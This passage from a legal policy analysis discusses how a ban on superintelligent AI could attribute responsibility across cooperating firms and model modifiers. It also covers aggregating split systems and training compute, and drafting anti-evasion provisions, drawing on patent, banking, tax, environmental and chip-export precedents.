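Now suppose the six companies have different owners, and the company with the router pays the other five to supply specialised systems that meet its requirements. No affiliate rule based on shares or board seats applies. "Controlling influence" may cover a supplier that takes all its instructions from its only customer, but not one with many other customers.

American patent law has dealt with this problem for years. A patent on a method covers a series of steps, and a company infringes it directly only if it performs every step itself or is legally responsible for whoever performs the others. Two companies can therefore try to avoid direct infringement by dividing the steps between them. Akamai, which delivers web content through a network of servers, had the exclusive licence to such a patent. Its competitor Limelight performed most of the steps but left its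 customers to "tag" the content they wanted Limelight to store.

Akamai argued that Limelight was at least liable for inducing its customers to infringe. In 2014 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument as the appeals court had framed it. Nobody can be liable for inducing an infringement that hasn't happened, and under the appeals court's existing rules there was none here, because no single person was responsible for all the steps. The justices acknowledged that a company might evade liability by dividing the steps with somebody it didn't direct or control. They sent the case back, leaving the appeals court free to reconsider when one party is responsible for another's acts.

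The appeals court did so in 2015 and broadened the rule. It held that one party is responsible for another's steps if it directs or controls them, or if the two form a joint enterprise. One way to direct or control another party is to make a benefit conditional on performing a step, in an arrangement where the first party also "establishes the manner or timing of that performance". Limelight's standard contract required customers to do the tagging if they wanted the service, and the company's engineers gave them instructions. The court therefore held Limelight responsible and restored the jury's verdict against it.

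Under this test, the company with the router would often be responsible. If it pays suppliers only for systems that pass its tests, and sets the data format and delivery dates, it has established the manner and timing of their work, and a court could treat it as having developed all five systems. It wouldn't be responsible if it bought five standard products that anyone could buy at the same price. A consortium could count as a joint enterprise, but only if its members have an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and an equal right to direct the work. It could fail the last condition by giving some members no vote.

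The comparison with patent law is limited in two ways. A court can see from a patent which steps make up the whole, but nobody can list the steps for making a superintelligence. A company can also directly infringe a patent without knowing it, so a legislature that borrowed the test for a crime with a possible life sentence would still need to require proof that the company intended the result or recklessly ignored the risk.

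Clause 22 of the UK draft instead treats an individual as having committed an offence if they are "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or take part in activities that contribute to it. This is broad enough to cover a supplier's engineer as well as its chief executive. The accused has a defence only if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

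But clause 22 applies only to individuals, and only when someone else has committed an offence. It therefore has the same gap as the patent rule under which Akamai lost in 2014. If none of the six companies has committed an offence by itself, the engineer cannot have contributed to one.

Clause 7 partly fills this gap by making it a separate offence to "facilitate" the development of a superintelligent system, even if nobody finishes the system. The offence applies to companies. A supplier that knows what the company with the router is planning, and designs a component for it, could be guilty even if the component is harmless alone. A supplier that doesn't know could still be guilty if it recklessly disregarded a substantial risk. The draft presumes such a risk when the supplier's work is materially connected with a material improvement in one of the listed dangerous abilities, such as attacking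 computer networks. A firm that improves a hacking system therefore faces a much greater risk of liability than one that improves an accounting system, although the final product may need both.

Clause 38 is the draft's broadest provision on companies that act through others. It treats a person as engaging in activities in the United Kingdom if they direct, control or "materially influence" how those activities are carried out there. Courts may consider who decided the funding, could end the project, allocated staff and computing power, or set the technical objectives. These factors would cover most parent companies and many large customers, and material influence is considerably easier to prove than control.

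However, clause 38 is about territory. Its subsection on directing and influencing begins "For the purposes of this Act", and a prosecutor could argue that these words create a general rule about when one person's activities count as another's. The defence would reply that the clause appears under the heading "Territorial application" and settles only whether a person acted in the United Kingdom, once an offence has been established. The defence has the better argument on the present wording. The drafters could easily fix this by moving the factors into Part 2, which contains the offences, and stating that a person who directs or controls another's work has done that work. They should probably leave out "materially influences" there, because an investor or an important customer can influence a project without knowing what it will produce.

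The US bill's rules on individuals seem narrower than clause 22. Tom's Guide reports that "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly violate the law could go to prison. Under that description, an ordinary engineer at a supplier might not be liable, which is fairer to employees but gives them less reason to refuse the work. The description also leaves unclear whether executives of a parent company or a large customer count as decision-makers for the company that built the system. A drafter could cover them by defining a decision-maker as anyone who had the power to approve, fund or stop the work, whoever employed them. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also reports penalties for circumvention, which may cover a contract made to avoid the ban even if an ordinary supply contract is lawful.

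### Strangers

A developer that publishes a model's weights may never learn who downloads them. If somebody else trains the model further or gives it a better scaffold, the two parties have no common owner and no contract beyond a standard licence. The law has to specify when the second party becomes responsible for the result.

As a rough criterion, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission set the threshold high so that the many businesses that make small adjustments to models wouldn't become providers.

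Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit of one third is 10^25 FLOP. Five unrelated firms then improve the model one after another, each using 9 × 10^24 FLOP and publishing its version for the next. Together they add 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, one and a half times what the original developer used, but none of them becomes a provider because each stayed under the limit.

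The criterion compares one modification with the original model, without adding the compute that earlier modifiers used. It also leaves unclear whether the "original" model for the second firm is the one that the developer released or the one that the second firm downloaded, which already contains the first firm's work. The table shows both possibilities, in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Firm | Compute it uses | Limit, if the original is the first release | Limit, if the original is the model it downloaded | All modifications so far |
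|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Third | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |

Counting earlier firms' modifications as part of the original model weakens the rule, because each modification raises the limit for the next. If each firm used just under a third of the compute already spent on the model it downloaded, the total would grow by a factor of almost 4/3 each time. After five firms, it would be close to 3 × 10^25 × (4/3)^5, or about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than four times the original.

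To stop the chain, the law would have to add the compute from earlier modifications to the modifier's own and compare the total with the first release. The second firm would then be over the limit, with a total of 1.8 against a limit of 1.0. This is hard on the second firm, which did no more than the first and may not know what the first did. A fairer version would require anyone who publishes a modified model to disclose its cumulative compute, and would count earlier work only if the modifier knew about it or could have looked it up.

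If the modifier of a model with systemic risk (the EU's category for the most powerful models) can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. All five firms would exceed that, so in this example they escape a provider's duties only if they know or can estimate how much compute the original developer used.

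The one-third rule has a more basic weakness for a ban, because the further training described earlier uses far less than a third of the original compute, and adding a scaffold involves no training at all. Ball's draft handles further training better, since anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights is the developer of the new version, however little compute they use. But someone who only adds a scaffold isn't a developer under his definition. They are a "deployer" if they offer the system to others and a "user" if they keep it to themselves, and the duty to publish a safety framework applies to neither.

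Ball also asks courts in ordinary lawsuits to consider who had "material control" of a system that caused harm, which requires both the technical ability to direct or modify the system and the legal authority to do so. Suppose one firm has the engineers and servers while another owns the rights and must approve every change. Each can argue that it lacked one of the two requirements, so nobody had material control. The draft creates no presumption either way, and a court could still hold one or both firms liable. In a criminal ban, the same definition would give firms a reason to separate ability from authority, so a drafter should require only one of them.

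When the contributors are strangers to one another, the simplest rule is to hold whoever completes the system responsible for all of it, including the parts others made. The fifth firm in the chain would then be the developer if its version is the first to exceed the ban's threshold, even though it contributed only 12 per cent of the total compute. The same would apply to a person who adds a scaffold. Since the offence would still require intent or recklessness, somebody who had no reason to expect the result would not be guilty of developing the system, but could be guilty of continuing to run it after a warning. The US bill's reference to "unaffiliated individuals" suggests that its sponsors also want to reach people who do this outside any company.

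This rule works less well when customers complete the system themselves. If five firms sell specialised systems and someone else publishes a free router, thousands of customers may each connect the parts on their own computers. Prosecuting them one at a time would be slow and often unfair. The router's publisher is a better target if they knew what it would complete, and the UK draft's offence of facilitating development might apply. But a simple router has many harmless uses, and its publisher may have written it years before anyone sold the five systems.

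## Writing a clause that adds systems together

When customers connect five specialised systems with a free router, a prosecutor has to persuade a judge that the result is "a system". An aggregation clause avoids that argument by stating in advance when several units count as one system. Its drafter must decide five things: what to add, what link must join the units, what period to cover, how to calculate the total, and where to stop adding.

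A clause that limits capability can use a looser link between systems than one that limits compute. Total compute can only rise as more systems join the group, so a loose link will eventually push almost any group over the limit. Capability doesn't necessarily rise with each new system, and a regulator still has to show that the whole group exceeds the threshold.

### What to add

Compute is easy to add because each operation is a separate event. If one model took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another took 5 × 10^24, the two together took 9 × 10^24, regardless of their capabilities. A regulator can similarly add chips by summing the operations each can perform per second.

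Adding two systems' scores doesn't measure what they can do together. Suppose each system outperforms humans in six domains, three of which are the same. The scores add up to twelve, which is over the limit of ten in the earlier example, although the systems cover only nine domains between them. Counting each domain once corrects that error, but it still assumes that the systems perform as well together as they do apart. Kim and colleagues found that working together can greatly improve or greatly reduce performance, depending on the task, so the tester has to connect the systems and measure their combined performance.

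Nobody can test every combination, since twenty systems form more than a million groups of two or more. The clause should require a link between systems partly so that the tester knows which groups to examine. It should also oblige each owner to give the tester access to its part. The tester should be allowed to connect the parts with the best router or orchestrator reasonably available, because a company that demonstrates its own group has a reason to connect them badly.

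### The link between the units

US banks must report large cash transactions. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All the bank's domestic branches count as one institution.

The words "by or on behalf of" give two alternative ways to link transactions. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, gives an example of each. In the first, a person deposits $5,000 in his own account and $6,000 in his employer's, and the bank must report $11,000 because the same person made both deposits. In the second, employees of two companies deposit $6,000 and $5,000. The companies have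 the same owner and address and continually mix their funds, so the bank has concluded that they aren't independent and adds the deposits together.

FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate even if they have the same owner, but lets a bank conclude otherwise from facts such as shared staff or one company repeatedly paying another's expenses. A drafter could use similar evidence for AI developers, such as shared engineers or weights, or one company paying for another's computing power. But FinCEN also warns that no universal rules apply and that the bank must consider all the circumstances. That is tolerable for a bank, which can file an unnecessary form when in doubt, but someone who faces prison for a wrong answer needs a more definite test.

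The cash rule also depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* describes a customer who gives cash to two agents of one money-transfer business on the same day. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, but the business knows about both. If the customer had used two unconnected businesses, neither would have known enough to add the sums. An AI ban shouldn't make the count depend on knowledge, because five suppliers may each know only about their own part. A regulator should decide whether the group exists without considering what each supplier knew, though a court should consider it when deciding whether a supplier is guilty.

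A clause for AI could use any of four links, and each has its own weakness.

| Link | What it may join by mistake | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Common control | A conglomerate's tax program and its drug-design program | Leave the parts with independent companies |
| Common objective | Diagnostic systems in unrelated hospitals | Write a separate objective for each part |
| Exchange of outputs | Two companies' booking agents | Use a router, so that the specialised systems exchange nothing with each other |
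| Joint operation | All the AI tools on one office network | Let customers connect the parts |

A clause could add systems together when they share a controller, share an objective, exchange outputs or operate jointly. Common control matters more for rules about affiliates than for deciding what counts as one system. A common objective is hard to prove from a company's own documents. A test based on exchanging outputs would have grouped the OpenAI agents of July 2026, which nobody had designed to work together. Joint operation is the best basis for a capability clause, because the danger comes from what the systems do together. But the clause needs to define "joint operation" in a way that covers five systems behind one router and excludes five unconnected programs on an office network.

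### Two sites with twelve chips each

A drafter can also list several kinds of link and count systems together if any one of them is present. MIRI's treaty draft does this for hardware. *Article II* (If Anyone Builds It) defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of linked AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 chip, 990 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Chips are linked if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host computers have a total bandwidth above 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

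Suppose a company has two sites with twelve H100s each. If the sites have no connection, each has a capacity of 12 and neither is a covered cluster. A 40-gigabit connection makes them one cluster with a capacity of 24, even if the two sites never work on the same job. With a 10-gigabit connection, they form a cluster only if they are networked to work together. Moving all 24 chips into one building also makes them a cluster, whatever the chips are used for.

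The bandwidth test alone would be easy to avoid. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits, so the company could send a complete copy over a 20-gigabit connection in 80 seconds. It could train a copy of the model at each site and average the two sets of weights every few hours without exceeding 25 gigabits per second. The words about performing workloads together cover this arrangement. They may not cover a company that sends the weights on a hard drive by courier, because it could deny that the sites were "networked". Replacing "networked" with "used" would remove that argument.

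A more basic problem is that the definition begins "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", and "any set", read literally, requires no link between the chips. Any seventeen H100s in the world would be a covered cluster. A court would probably reject that reading because it makes the three links pointless, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by deleting the words.

### Parts that nobody has assembled

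A clause that applies only to systems already working together leaves out a company that sells all the parts and lets the customer connect them. US patent law had the same gap. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Deepsouth Packing Co., Inc. v. Laitram Corp* (1972) concerned machines that remove the veins from shrimp. Laitram's patents prevented Deepsouth from making or selling its machines in the United States, so Deepsouth planned to make the parts there and ship them to foreign customers in three boxes. A customer could assemble the 1¾-ton machine in less than an hour, and Deepsouth charged the same price as for an assembled one.

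The appeals court had ruled against Deepsouth, warning that a technical reading would permit schemes "perhaps as simple as omitting an important screw" (quoted in Patently-O's *Exporting Patents*, 2022). The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. It held that a patent on a new combination of old parts, such as this one, protects only "the operable assembly of the whole", and said the Court would need a clear signal from Congress before extending that protection. The four dissenters objected that the decision rewarded "the artful competitor".

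The same court reached the opposite result for pistol kits in *VanDerStok*, largely because the gun statute expressly covers convertible weapons, while the patent statute covered only making, using or selling the invention. If an AI ban covers only making or operating a system, a seller of unassembled parts could argue, as Deepsouth did, that supplying the parts is not making the whole.

Congress responded to *Deepsouth* by adding § 271(f) to the patent statute, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The text, in U.S. Code's *Infringement of Patents* (2011), applies to components supplied after 8 November 1984. One paragraph covers anyone who supplies "all or a substantial portion of the components" from the United States in a way that actively induces someone to combine them abroad. Another covers anyone who supplies even one component, but only if it is specially made or adapted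 for the invention and has no substantial lawful use. The supplier must also know this and intend the component to be combined abroad.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled in 2017 that a single component cannot be a "substantial portion" (SCOTUSblog's *Life Technologies Corporation v. Promega Corporation*). In that case, Life Technologies made genetic testing kits in the United Kingdom from five components, one of which, an enzyme, came from the United States.

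It read the phrase as referring to the number of components, so the importance of the enzyme made no difference. It also declined to define how close to "all" a supplier must come, as the *Federal Circuit Patent Bulletin* points out. More than thirty years after Congress wrote the provision, it was still unclear whether supplying two components out of five would be enough.

The number of parts is an even worse measure for AI, because the developer chooses how many there are. A company that supplies three of a group's five systems could merge them into one product and claim to supply only one of three. Liability under an AI clause should instead depend on whether the parts a company supplies would exceed the threshold once connected. For the supplier of a single part, the second paragraph of § 271(f) is a better model, since it is based on knowledge and intent rather than on the fraction of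 parts supplied.

### The period

The cash rule adds transactions together only within one business day, which keeps the bank's task manageable but makes the rule easy to avoid. Somebody who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday stays under the limit on both days. A separate crime, structuring, covers people who do this to avoid a report.

Ireland used a much longer period for forestry. EU law required an environmental assessment of projects likely to have significant effects, and Ireland required one for new forests of more than 70 hectares. Ireland counted adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years towards the 70 hectares. An applicant who planted 60 hectares and then another 60 next to them two years later therefore needed an assessment, but could have avoided it by waiting four years.

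In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, found this inadequate because different developers could plant side by side, each staying within 70 hectares over three years, without any assessment. The court held that a state which sets thresholds by size must also ensure that splitting projects doesn't defeat the purpose of the law. Ireland objected that nobody had proved any abuse of the thresholds. The court answered that the wording of the legislation was defective, so the European Commission didn't have to wait for harm.

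Much can also escape the law without any plan to evade it. In the Burren, a limestone area of exceptional natural interest, a survey found 59 new land reclamation sites covering 256 hectares. The average site was about 4 hectares, and the threshold was 100. Most of the landowners had probably never thought about the threshold. A rule that added sites together only if they had been split deliberately, or only if they had the same owner, would have missed them.

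The judgment is less useful for writing the clause, because it required Ireland to prevent splitting without prescribing a method, and it didn't make any landowner liable for a neighbour's work. A criminal ban has to specify both how to add systems together and who is responsible.

A capability clause should require only a short period of joint work. The OpenAI agents exchanged messages for only six days, so a three-month requirement would have missed them. The regulator should also be able to retest a group as it grows. One Irish peat project began below the 50-hectare threshold in 1994 and had already passed it when somebody asked in 1996 whether it needed an assessment.

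### Adding up training compute

A compute clause doesn't need a calendar period if it adds up the compute used over each model's history. The EU does this with its 10^25 FLOP threshold, which the European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe as a "cumulative amount" of computing power. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes compute from all activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Synthetic data is training material that another model has produced, so the EU total can include some inference compute.

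The total for a smaller version of a model also includes the compute used for the original. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this applies to distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, and to quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model's lifecycle begins with its first large pre-training run, and that it remains the same model throughout unless another actor significantly modifies it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

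This method adds up the compute used in each stage of one model's development, but not the compute of different models that work side by side. A clause that also added those together would soon cover harmless products. For example, an online shop that sells 200 small models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, would have a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though adding up their compute doesn't make any of the models more capable.

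MIRI's treaty draft doesn't add together the compute used in separate runs. Its *Article IV* prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23. Runs below 10^22 need no report or approval. A developer could therefore train a model further in a hundred runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each without reporting any of them. Together the runs would use 9 × 10^23 FLOP, nine times the limit for one post-training run. A government could argue that the hundred runs are a single run, but the article has no rule for when to count several runs as one.

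*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, bases its limit on the compute "required to develop" AI systems. That wording could cover several runs that contribute to the same system. But the draft has no rule for adding up their compute, and a developer could argue that "required" means the least compute that would have been enough, not the amount it used.

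Suppose a law sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains three models with 4 × 10^25 FLOP each, then merges them into one, for example by making each a part of a larger network. A limit on each training run would not cover the merged model, because no run used more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the merger may take very little compute. If the law instead counts all the compute used to train the merged model and its parts, the three runs alone total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model is illegal.

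A law that only copied the wording of Recital 111 might not reach this result. The developer could say that it intended the earlier runs to improve three other models, especially if it had already sold those models separately. The clause should expressly count every run that contributed to the merged model's weights. It should also state that merging models counts as developing a new one, since the merger is what takes the total over the limit.

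The law must count each training run only once. Suppose the three models had shared a pre-training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer then trained each separately with another 10^25. Each model still has a history of 4 × 10^25, and the three histories still add up to 1.2 × 10^26, but that total counts the shared run three times. The developer actually used 3 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the limit. Counting a shared run more than once would be a common mistake, because averaging the weights of several models usually works only if the models started from the same weights.

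The operations being added must also be comparable. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while MIRI's draft uses the higher of two totals, one converted to 16-bit equivalents and the other counted in the format used. Without such a rule, a developer could choose the format that gives the lowest total.

### An illustrative clause and its limits

For capability, a drafter could combine the five choices in one sentence:

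> *This clause is an illustration and is not taken from any published draft.* Any group of AI systems counts as one AI system if, on three or more days in any 30-day period, its members work on parts of the same task or receive tasks from software that chooses among them, or if somebody has built or supplied them to work in either way. A tester must measure the group's capabilities with its members connected, whoever owns them, and must not count work that people do.

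The sentence covers both the company with five systems and a router and the OpenAI agents. The words "built or supplied" let the law apply before anyone switches the group on. They also cover a seller who ships the parts separately. A conglomerate's tax and drug-design programs count as separate systems unless software connects them.

The main objection to any such clause is that a loose link makes the whole internet one system. If a chain of messages were enough, an agent that books hotels would be grouped with the hotel's agent, the bank's agent that the hotel's agent messages, and so on around the world. Requiring every member to deal with every other would prevent that, but it would also exclude an ordinary team in which five specialists each report to an orchestrator and never to one another. The illustration links agents by their shared task instead. The hotel's agent and the bank's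 agent may work together on one payment, but that doesn't join them to every other agent that either has dealt with.

The clause also doesn't cover a large bank just because its thousands of employees and dozens of AI tools together already outperform any individual in many domains. Employees aren't AI systems, so the tester must leave out their work. In the Irish case, the court similarly didn't count the effects of sheep farming. It accepted that overgrazing could harm the environment, but the Commission hadn't shown that sheep farming was a "project" under the law. If the bank later automates so much that its connected tools outperform humans in most domains without the staff, the clause applies, because those tools form the kind of system the legislature meant to ban.

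A capability clause that joins too many systems does limited harm, because the group must still exceed the threshold. The larger burden is testing, which a regulator could reduce by first counting the domains in which the members already outperform humans, then testing only groups whose count is near the limit. This works well for routers. For teams with an orchestrator, the regulator should start testing at a lower count, because these teams can sometimes do things that no member can do alone.

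A tight link has the opposite weakness, since developers can design around it. A company could connect its systems on only two days a month, or pay clerks to pass requests between systems so that no software does the choosing. A drafter could deal with the clerks fairly easily by extending the UK draft's rule on nominal human roles to treat the clerks as part of the software. The illustrative clause would cover the two-day arrangement only if the company built the systems to work together, which it probably did.

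A menu is harder to draft against than a router. The company could show customers five buttons marked "law", "chemistry" and so on, and let them choose. No software chooses among the systems, so they remain separate under the illustration, and customers lose very little. The legislature can probably accept this if the ban concerns threats to national security, because the five systems never work together. But if the ban depends on how many domains a system covers, the company can largely avoid it by using a menu.

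The drafter could respond by treating all the systems that one supplier offers as a single system. But a supplier that sells a chess program, a translation program and nine other narrow tools might then have a banned product, even though no customer uses more than one of them. A legislature that counts domains has to choose between letting split systems escape the ban and banning collections of narrow tools like this one.

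## Provisions against deliberate evasion

A developer can read an aggregation clause and look for an arrangement its wording doesn't cover, such as the menu that lets customers choose among five systems themselves. An anti-evasion provision can cover arrangements the drafter didn't foresee, because it depends on the developer's purpose rather than on how the systems are connected. However, the government usually has to prove that purpose.

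Legislatures have written provisions against deliberate evasion in three ways. Some provisions make it a crime to arrange one's affairs to avoid a rule, some let officials disregard the arrangement, and some let officials change the rule quickly once people find a way around it.

### Making evasion a crime

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and 31 U.S.C. § 5324 makes it a crime, known as structuring, to split up a transaction "for the purpose of evading" that requirement. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Structuring is a crime even if the money is legal, though the same deposits would be lawful if the customer made them for another reason.

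In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court had to decide how much a customer must know. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a casino $160,000 and brought $100,000 in cash to pay towards the debt. The casino told him that it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque. When he learned that banks also had to report large cash transactions, he bought several cheques, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

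Ratzlaf clearly meant to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him. But the penalty provision at the time covered only people who broke the law "willfully". The Court held 5–4 that the government therefore had to prove he knew structuring was illegal, not just that he knew about the reports. It observed that people may want to avoid a report for reasons unrelated to crime, such as a fear that it will attract burglars.

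About eight months later, Congress gave § 5324 its own penalty provision without the word "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove that a customer knew about the reporting requirement and split the money to avoid it, but not that the customer knew splitting it was a crime.

A drafter could similarly make it an offence to divide an AI system, or its development, in order to stay outside the ban. The provision should omit "willfully" and state that the accused need not have known that the division was illegal. Otherwise a developer could defend itself with a lawyer's honest but mistaken opinion that the split was lawful.

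Purpose would still be harder to prove than in a structuring case. Ratzlaf had the full $100,000 before he divided it, whereas an AI company may never have had an undivided system. A run of $9,500 deposits is also suspicious in itself. Five systems that each outperform humans in four domains are well below a limit of ten, so a court could not infer motive from their scores. Two systems with exactly ten domains each would look much more suspicious.

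### The circumvention penalty in the US bill

Sanders and Casar promised penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" their ban, and their September release in the Orlando Advocate repeats the phrase. The bill, now numbered S. 5493, may not contain a matching offence. Tom's Guide and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) both describe a broad prohibition with penalties for reckless violations, but neither mentions an offence of attempted violation or circumvention.

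According to Reason, the text defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them, and internal deployment counts. This covers some split systems without proof of purpose, for example if one of the company's five systems can automate AI research. The word "fund" may also cover a parent company or a customer that pays for the work.

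But the prohibition may not cover five systems that individually have none of the listed characteristics but together outperform humans in every domain. That would depend partly on whether a court treats the list as complete. If the six characteristics are only examples, the phrase "could lead to" might cover almost any useful component.

The word "circumvent" alone wouldn't make clear what conduct a ban forbids. A company that stays outside a ban hasn't violated it, so "circumvent" must either cover some conduct that is otherwise legal or add nothing to "violate". The structuring statute is clearer because it names the rule people must not evade and the kind of conduct it forbids.

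### Disregarding the arrangement

Companies in the United States must notify the government before large mergers. Under a federal regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, officials disregard any transaction or other device used "for the purpose of avoiding" this duty and apply the law to the substance of the deal.

The regulation gives an example much like the company with five systems. The owner of twenty hardware stores, each a separate corporation, agrees to sell them all for more than $50 million, the basic notification threshold before annual adjustments. The parties sign five contracts, each covering four stores for $12 million, and complete them on five successive days. No single contract is large enough to require notification, but officials treat the five as one sale of $60 million.

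With a similar power, an AI regulator could treat the five systems as one. It could do the same if the company replaced its router with a menu to avoid the ban.

The UK's general anti-abuse rule for tax, part of the Finance Act 2013, adds a second condition to a test of purpose. The tax authority, HMRC, must first show that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. Many innocent decisions meet that condition, including putting money into a pension, so HMRC must also show that the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

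Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. A judge who thinks a scheme was unreasonable must still ask whether somebody else could reasonably disagree. The factors listed in the Act include whether the results fit the policy of the tax rules, whether the scheme contains contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the taxpayer meant to exploit a shortcoming in the rules. HMRC must seek an independent panel's opinion before it acts, and a court must take that opinion into account. If HMRC succeeds, it recalculates the tax, and since 2016 it has also been able to charge a penalty of 60 per cent of the tax advantage.

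The test would treat a company that trains five specialised systems differently from one that sells five filtered copies of a single general model. Both versions of the split system produce a service that the legislature meant to ban. But training specialised systems is an ordinary engineering method that somebody could reasonably defend, while the filtered copies are plainly contrived, because the company pays to run five copies of a general model and then stops each one from using most of its abilities.

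That leniency is sensible in tax, where a clever scheme costs the Treasury money and Parliament can close the gap the following year, but it is too generous for a ban on something the legislature considers catastrophic. A drafter could make the test only whether the division was reasonable in light of the ban's purpose, not whether somebody else might reasonably think so.

The law also has to specify what happens once officials disregard the division. HMRC recalculates the tax bill, and merger officials demand a notification. An AI regulator would need express power to make the company disconnect the systems, withdraw some of them from sale or destroy the model weights.

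### Changing the limit after developers respond

On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main limit applied only to chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

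About a month later, Nvidia announced a version for China called the A800. It had the same processing score but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second, so exporters needed no licence. In March 2023 the company announced the H800, based on its newer H100, with the data rate cut from 900 to about 400. The H100's processing score is above 15,000, more than three times the limit, but the H800 was legal because it met only one of the two conditions.

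The government published revised limits on 17 October 2023 and applied them to Nvidia's chips six days later. By then, Chinese companies had been able to buy the A800 legally for almost a year, and they kept the chips they had bought. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The new rule kept the figure of 4,800 and dropped the condition about data rates. To prevent buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones, it also covered chips with a score of at least 1,600 and a density (score divided by area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. If a designer divided an A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal chips, each would score 1,664 with a density of about 6.0, so the limit would still apply. With four equal chips, each would score only 1,248 and be legal.

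Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400 in another part of the revised rule. The US government began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, about eighteen months after revising the limits.

If an AI ban includes a power to amend it, the regulator should therefore be able to change the threshold, what the law measures, and what it counts as one unit. Lowering the threshold alone may not be enough, as the example of the company with five systems shows. A drafter should also avoid making the ban depend on two conditions unless both are necessary, because a developer can avoid such a ban by failing to meet just one of them.

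ControlAI's UK draft lets the Home Secretary add to the lists of precursors, but not amend the definition of superintelligence in clause 3. Both Houses of Parliament must approve any addition to the list of dangerous abilities. The draft seems to intend the same for additional research aims, such as automating AI research, but clause 6 refers to the wrong subsection. On a literal reading, regulations adding research aims could take effect unless Parliament objected. Intentionally pursuing a listed research aim carries a sentence of up to life imprisonment, so the Home Secretary could create a crime with that penalty without a vote in Parliament.

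US officials used to need six to twelve months to add a new drug to the list of controlled substances, and chemists sold slightly altered drugs in the meantime. In 1984 Congress allowed the Attorney General to ban a drug temporarily after 30 days' notice, for one year with an extension of up to six months. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), even though people could go to prison for breaking a temporary ban. An AI regulator could have a similar power to change what the superintelligence ban covers, with each change lapsing unless the legislature confirms it.

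An amendment can't make earlier conduct criminal, but it may be more effective for AI than it was for chips. The US government couldn't take back chips that were already in China, whereas a regulator can order a company to stop running a system on its own servers from the day the new limit takes effect.

### Proving why a developer divided its system

The A800 also shows why purpose alone is a poor test of evasion. Nvidia slowed the chip's connections in order to comply with the limit, but limits are supposed to make companies do that. An AI developer that removes dangerous abilities from its model also acts for the purpose of staying outside the ban, and the legislature should welcome this. The offence or the power to disregard should therefore apply only if the arrangement also substantially preserves the result that the law forbids.

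With that condition in place, the drafter can choose between two tests of purpose. The result of a *main-purpose test* depends on whether avoiding the ban was the actual developer's main reason, or one of its main reasons, for choosing the design. The result of an *objective test* depends on whether a reasonable developer would have chosen the design if there were no ban. The table shows how both tests apply to four designs, leaving aside the condition about the forbidden result.

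| Design | Main-purpose test | Objective test |
|---|---|---|
| Five specialists that cost less to run than one general system | Not evasion | Not evasion |
| The same five, but emails show that the company chose them to avoid the ban | Evasion | Not evasion |
| Five filtered copies of a general model, with no revealing emails | Hard to prove | Evasion |
| A general model from which the developer has removed most abilities | Evasion | Probably evasion |

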